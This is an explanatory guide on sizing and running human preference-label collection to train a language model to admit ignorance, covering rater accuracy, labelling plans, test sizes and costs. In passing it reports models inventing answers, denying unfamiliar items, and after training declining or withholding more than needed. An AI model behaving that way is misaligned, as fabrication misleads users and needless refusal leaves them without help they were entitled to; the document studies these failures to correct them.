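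Suppose the two raters agree on 136 of the 200 pairs, or 68%. Solving the earlier formula for agreement, A = q² + (1 − q)², gives each rater's accuracy q, provided that errors are independent:

q = (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

For A = 0.68, the square root of 2A − 1 is 0.6, so each rater is right about 80% of the time. With only 200 pairs, the true agreement rate could be between about 61.5% and 74.5%, so each rater's accuracy could be between about 74% and 85%.

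The equation has a second solution, 20%, because raters who usually prefer a confident guess would agree with each other as often as raters who usually reject one. That preference is a risk for this behavior, since *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) warns that RLHF can treat an admission of ignorance as unhelpful.

The 80% figure also depends on all pairs being equally hard. If 36% of the pairs were obvious and raters guessed at random on the rest, they would still agree 68% of the time but average only 68% accuracy. Shared errors have a similar effect. If both raters fell for the same wrong response on 10% of pairs, 68% agreement would correspond to an accuracy of about 69%.

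Real raters violate both assumptions. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026), a study of grammar correction, used three language models as judges and checked 100 of their verdicts against people's. Where the people reached a consensus, the models' majority verdict matched it on 77.4% of pairs when the models were unanimous and 57.9% when they split. Individual raters also have habits that affect many of their judgments. When *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) accounted for these habits, the number of ratings needed for a significant result went up. The developer should therefore spread the 400 judgments over 40 people rather than two.

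For this behavior, the developer can also check accuracy directly, because the pilot includes the right answers. Raters might be right 90% of the time when the model knows the answer and only 64% when it doesn't. That would also produce 68% agreement, but it would show a bias against admitting ignorance, which the instructions should address.

Better instructions can save many labels. The number of comparisons needed is proportional to one over the square of the margin, which here is proportional to 1/(2A − 1), where A is the agreement rate. Raising agreement from 68% to 78% would cut the number by about 36%, provided the raters make fewer errors and don't just share more of them. *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) ran three trial studies with five raters each before its main collection, and used them to simplify the instructions and require longer explanations.

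### Repeated labels or new pairs

Suppose the developer has a budget of 3,000 judgments. They could collect one label on each of 3,000 pairs, or three labels on each of 1,000 pairs and keep the majority verdict. If each rater is right 80% of the time, a majority of three is right 89.6% of the time.

| Plan | Accuracy of each verdict | Most bits per pair | Most bits in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 pairs, one label each | 80% | 0.278 | 834 |
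| 1,000 pairs, three labels each | 89.6% | 0.518 | 518 |

For the same number of judgments, labeling new pairs gives up to 60% more information than collecting three labels per pair, and it covers more prompts. This ignores the cost of preparing a pair. Collecting three labels per pair is better once preparing a pair costs more than about 1.3 times as much as judging it once, which is likely if an expert has to write or check the responses.

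Evidence from model training also mostly favors new pairs over repeated labels. *Clean or Annotate* (2021) compared 12,000 examples labeled once with 4,000 labeled three times. According to Dorner and Hardt's *Don't Label Twice* (2024), its results favor single labels for fine-tuning language models with realistic noise. They also cite an older study in which repeated labels worked better for some decision trees when the labels were very noisy.

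The developer should still get second labels on about a tenth of the pairs, to see whether agreement changes during collection.

Developers also have to choose between cheap, weak labels and more expensive, high-quality ones. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) priced weak labels at 10 cents and high-quality ones at $1, then fine-tuned a Llama model on different mixtures. Buying only weak labels worked best with budgets of $64 or less, and buying only high-quality labels worked best above $1,024. The thresholds depend on those prices and models, but the pattern suggests that a developer with a larger budget should spend more on each judgment.

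### Pairs that rule out lookalikes

An assistant could seem to have learned to admit ignorance when it has only learned to hedge everything or decline more questions. The developer can include pairs in which these habits lead to the wrong choice:

| Question | Preferred response | Rejected response | Lookalike that the pair rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model doesn't know | "I don't know when it opened." | "It may have opened around 1843." | Hedging a guess |
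| Model knows | "It opened in 1912." | "I don't know when it opened." | Declining every question |
| Model knows | "It opened in 1912." | "I'm not sure, but it may have opened in 1912." | Hedging every answer |
| Subject is newer than the model's information | "I have no information about that theater." | "That theater doesn't exist." | Denying whatever is unfamiliar |

A model's habit of denying whatever is unfamiliar is easy to overlook. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested for it with questions about the video game *Minecraft*, including 300 about features added after the cut-off date of the documents the models could consult. One question asked how much protection copper horse armor gives. Gemma 4 31B replied that its documents didn't contain the answer. Qwen3 32B replied that the armor wasn't a recognized item and would give no protection, and Llama 3.3 70B made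 up a value of 8 points, when the correct answer was 4. When the researchers counted denials as admissions of ignorance, some of their main findings changed.

Tamber and colleagues' experiment shows how a model can learn a lookalike that training leaves unchecked. They wanted AI agents to keep sensitive details out of messages while including everything the recipient needed. One of their reward models learned from human preferences and from labels for leaked details, but not from labels for missing information, which were too rare. A four-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with this reward model leaked sensitive details in 35% of its messages, down from 63%. But it left out relevant information in 60%, up from 49%, so it had partly learned to withhold more information of every kind.

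The model could also learn to give shorter answers instead of learning to admit ignorance, because "I don't know" is usually shorter than a guess. *Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation* (2026) kept only pairs of hospital summaries that differed by at most six scored claims, so that a model couldn't learn to be accurate just by writing less. The developer here can write longer admissions of ignorance for half of the pairs, for example by having the model suggest where to look.

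### Collecting in rounds

The idealized calculation with 66 tendencies suggested that a few hundred comparisons could be enough, but experiments with real models have used more, such as the 4,000 pairs per value in the study of 49 values. A reasonable plan is to start with 500 comparisons, divided equally among the four kinds of pair, and double the total each round up to 8,000. The responses in each round should come from the latest model.

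After each round, the developer retrains the original model on all the labels so far and plots the test result against the logarithm of the number of labels. Measured gains from preference tuning form a nearly straight line on such a plot, so each doubling of the labels should improve the result by about the same amount until something else limits it. Training can also vary by chance, which is why *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) used three random seeds and two separate sets of questions.

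Here are some possible results on a test set with equal numbers of questions that the model can and can't answer:

| Comparisons | Admits ignorance when it doesn't know | Answers correctly when it knows | Average | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 96% | 63% | – |
| 500 | 44% | 96% | 70% | 7 |
| 1,000 | 56% | 95% | 75.5% | 5.5 |
| 2,000 | 66% | 94% | 80% | 4.5 |
| 4,000 | 71% | 91% | 81% | 1 |

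The developer needs to look at both rates. Between 2,000 and 4,000 comparisons, admissions rose by five points, but the model also left more questions unanswered that it could have gotten right. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) notes that studies of such training typically report only one score, which can hide this trade-off.

Before the first round, the developer should set a target and the smallest gain that justifies another doubling. With a target of 90% and a minimum gain of two points, the stopping rule is:

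1. Stop if the average is above 90% by more than the test's margin of error.
2. If a doubling gains less than two points, pause and look for a fault in the data.
3. If there is a fault, correct it and retrain before buying more labels.
4. If there is no fault, double once more, and stop if that also gains less than two points.
5. Stop at 8,000 comparisons in any case.

Pausing data collection is harder with an outside vendor. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes that the weekly deliveries should be visibly improving the model by week four or five of a six-week contract. Vendors also plan their workforces weeks or months ahead, so a developer can't always delay the next batch. The test set and training code therefore have to be ready before the first batch arrives.

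### Finding out why a curve is flat

Noisy labels, poor coverage and a confounded feature (one that always accompanies the intended behavior in the training pairs) can all produce the same flat curve, but there is a separate check for each.

| Cause | Check | Result that points to this cause | What to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy labels | Experts relabel 200 random training pairs | They reverse many of the labels | Instructions, raters or the labels themselves |
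| Poor coverage | Break down the test results by subject and type of question | The model does well on familiar types and badly on others | Add prompts and responses of the missing types |
| Confounded feature | Test the model on 100 new pairs that set the behavior against a lookalike | It favors the lookalike | Add more pairs that separate the two |

The developer can start with whichever check takes the least effort. Breaking down existing results takes almost none, and the 100 pairs need no human raters if the developer knows the right answers. In the example, the falling rate of correct answers suggests a confounded feature, because the model may be learning to decline more questions in general.

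A completely flat curve suggests a shared bias more than random errors, as with the 12 million unchecked comparisons in Liu and colleagues' *Skywork-Reward-V2*. An independent reward model can help find suspicious labels, as Djuhera and colleagues showed, but experts should also check some of the others, in case the reward model has the same bias.

Noise can also make a curve look flat when the model is still improving. If raters are right 80% of the time, even a perfect reward model will match only about 80% of their labels on new pairs. So the developer should measure progress against known answers or carefully checked labels.

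Agreement with a larger set of labels from the same source has a similar weakness. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) used a vision-language model to compare paintings, and found that rankings from 612 of the 1,225 possible pairs correlated at 0.986 with the ranking from all of them. This check can show when a ranking has stopped changing, but not whether it is right, because the ranking from a consistently biased judge would settle in the same way.

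Poor coverage can mean missing responses as well as missing prompts. If the model never admits ignorance about medical questions, pairs drawn from its own responses won't contain the desired behavior. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* warns about this gap in DPO data. The developer can find such gaps by sampling 20 responses to each failed question, and fill them by writing the missing admissions.

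If all three checks pass, the model may be unable to distinguish questions it can answer correctly from those it can't. Ni and colleagues found that a model's sampled answers tend to agree more often when the model is right. If the developer's model gives answers that agree just as often when it is wrong, a better model or a search tool may help more than additional comparisons.

### How many test questions

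The test set needs its own calculation, because its size depends on the smallest difference the developer wants to detect. Suppose judges compare the tuned model with the original on new prompts, and the developer wants to distinguish a 55% win rate from 50%. The usual standard is 5% significance, meaning a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none, and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The number of comparisons needed is

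n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) / 0.05]² ≈ 780

A 60% win rate takes only about 190 comparisons, and a 52% win rate takes about 4,900.

Rater errors make real differences harder to detect. If the tuned model is truly better on 55% of prompts and raters are right 80% of the time, it will win only 53% of comparisons, and detecting that difference takes about 2,200 comparisons. Using the majority vote of three raters on each prompt would cut the prompts needed to about 1,250 but raise the judgments needed to about 3,750. This agrees with Dorner and Hardt, who prove that, for a large enough budget, the best way to find the more accurate of two classifiers is to label more items once each rather than fewer items several times, except in unusual cases.

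More raters per question help when the developer wants to measure how opinions vary. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, recommend more than ten raters per question in that case, and more questions when only the majority view matters. In their simulations, about 1,000 ratings could give reproducible results if the developer chose the right balance between the number of questions and the number of raters per question.

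The stopping rule needs a test that can detect a gain of two points. If two versions of the model get different results on 10% of questions, the test needs about 2,000 questions at the same significance and power. Since the developer uses these questions after every round, the final result should come from a separate set that wasn't used in any decision.

For rare but serious failures, such as inventing a drug dose, the developer needs an upper limit on the failure rate. If the true rate is f, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 independent trials is (1 − f)³⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5% when f is about 1%, so 300 trials without a failure put the rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and one failure in 300 raises it to about 1.6%.

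The trials have to be independent. If the 300 prompts are ten rewordings each of 30 questions, they may provide little more information than 30 independent trials, which would put the limit near 10%. The judge also has to detect the failures. If it misses one in five, the limit from 300 clean results rises from 1% to about 1.25%.

The limit applies only to prompts like those in the test. *AbstentionBench* (2025) found that models declined nearly all the unanswerable questions in one dataset and almost none in another. Results also depend on how the model is run. Thakur and colleagues found that, without retrieved documents, letting a model reason before answering significantly reduced correct admissions in eight of 13 models, even with the same weights. The developer should therefore test the model with the settings and tools that users will have. The tests for carry-over, conflict and survival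 each need enough questions of their own.

### What published projects collected and paid

For *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber and colleagues paid 599 people £10 an hour and collected 3,516 judgments on 1,350 pairs. At least two people judged each training pair and at least three judged each test pair. Raters agreed on which response was better 78.1% of the time, which suggests an accuracy of about 87% by the pilot formula. That estimate is probably too high, because the researchers had removed pairs on which most of their model judges couldn't agree on a winner, and raters could change their choice after seeing an AI-written comparison. The 68% in the example is closer to the 60–75% that *TaP* uses as a benchmark for agreement between people.

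Other projects have used similar amounts of data for one behavior. The hospital-summary project trained on 1,513 pairs, with an automatic checker in place of human raters. Ni and colleagues used 1,000 labels marking answers as right or wrong and got about 98% of the benefit of using more than 560,000. But they had first trained the model to predict how consistent its own answers would be, using the full set of questions and no human labels. Their method also produces a confidence score before the model answers, so their result doesn't show how many comparisons would teach a model to admit ignorance in words.

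The full example plan takes up to 11,400 judgments: 400 for the pilot, 8,000 for training, 800 second labels and 2,200 for the final comparison. At two minutes each and £10 an hour, the total would be about £3,800 before platform fees. Simpler judgments cost less. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) reports that labeling short comments for hate speech cost about 8 cents per label with people and about a tenth of a cent with GPT-5.2. At those prices, 11,400 labels would cost about $950 from people or $12 from the model. A specialist vendor can cost far more, as in Lambert's $500,000 example.
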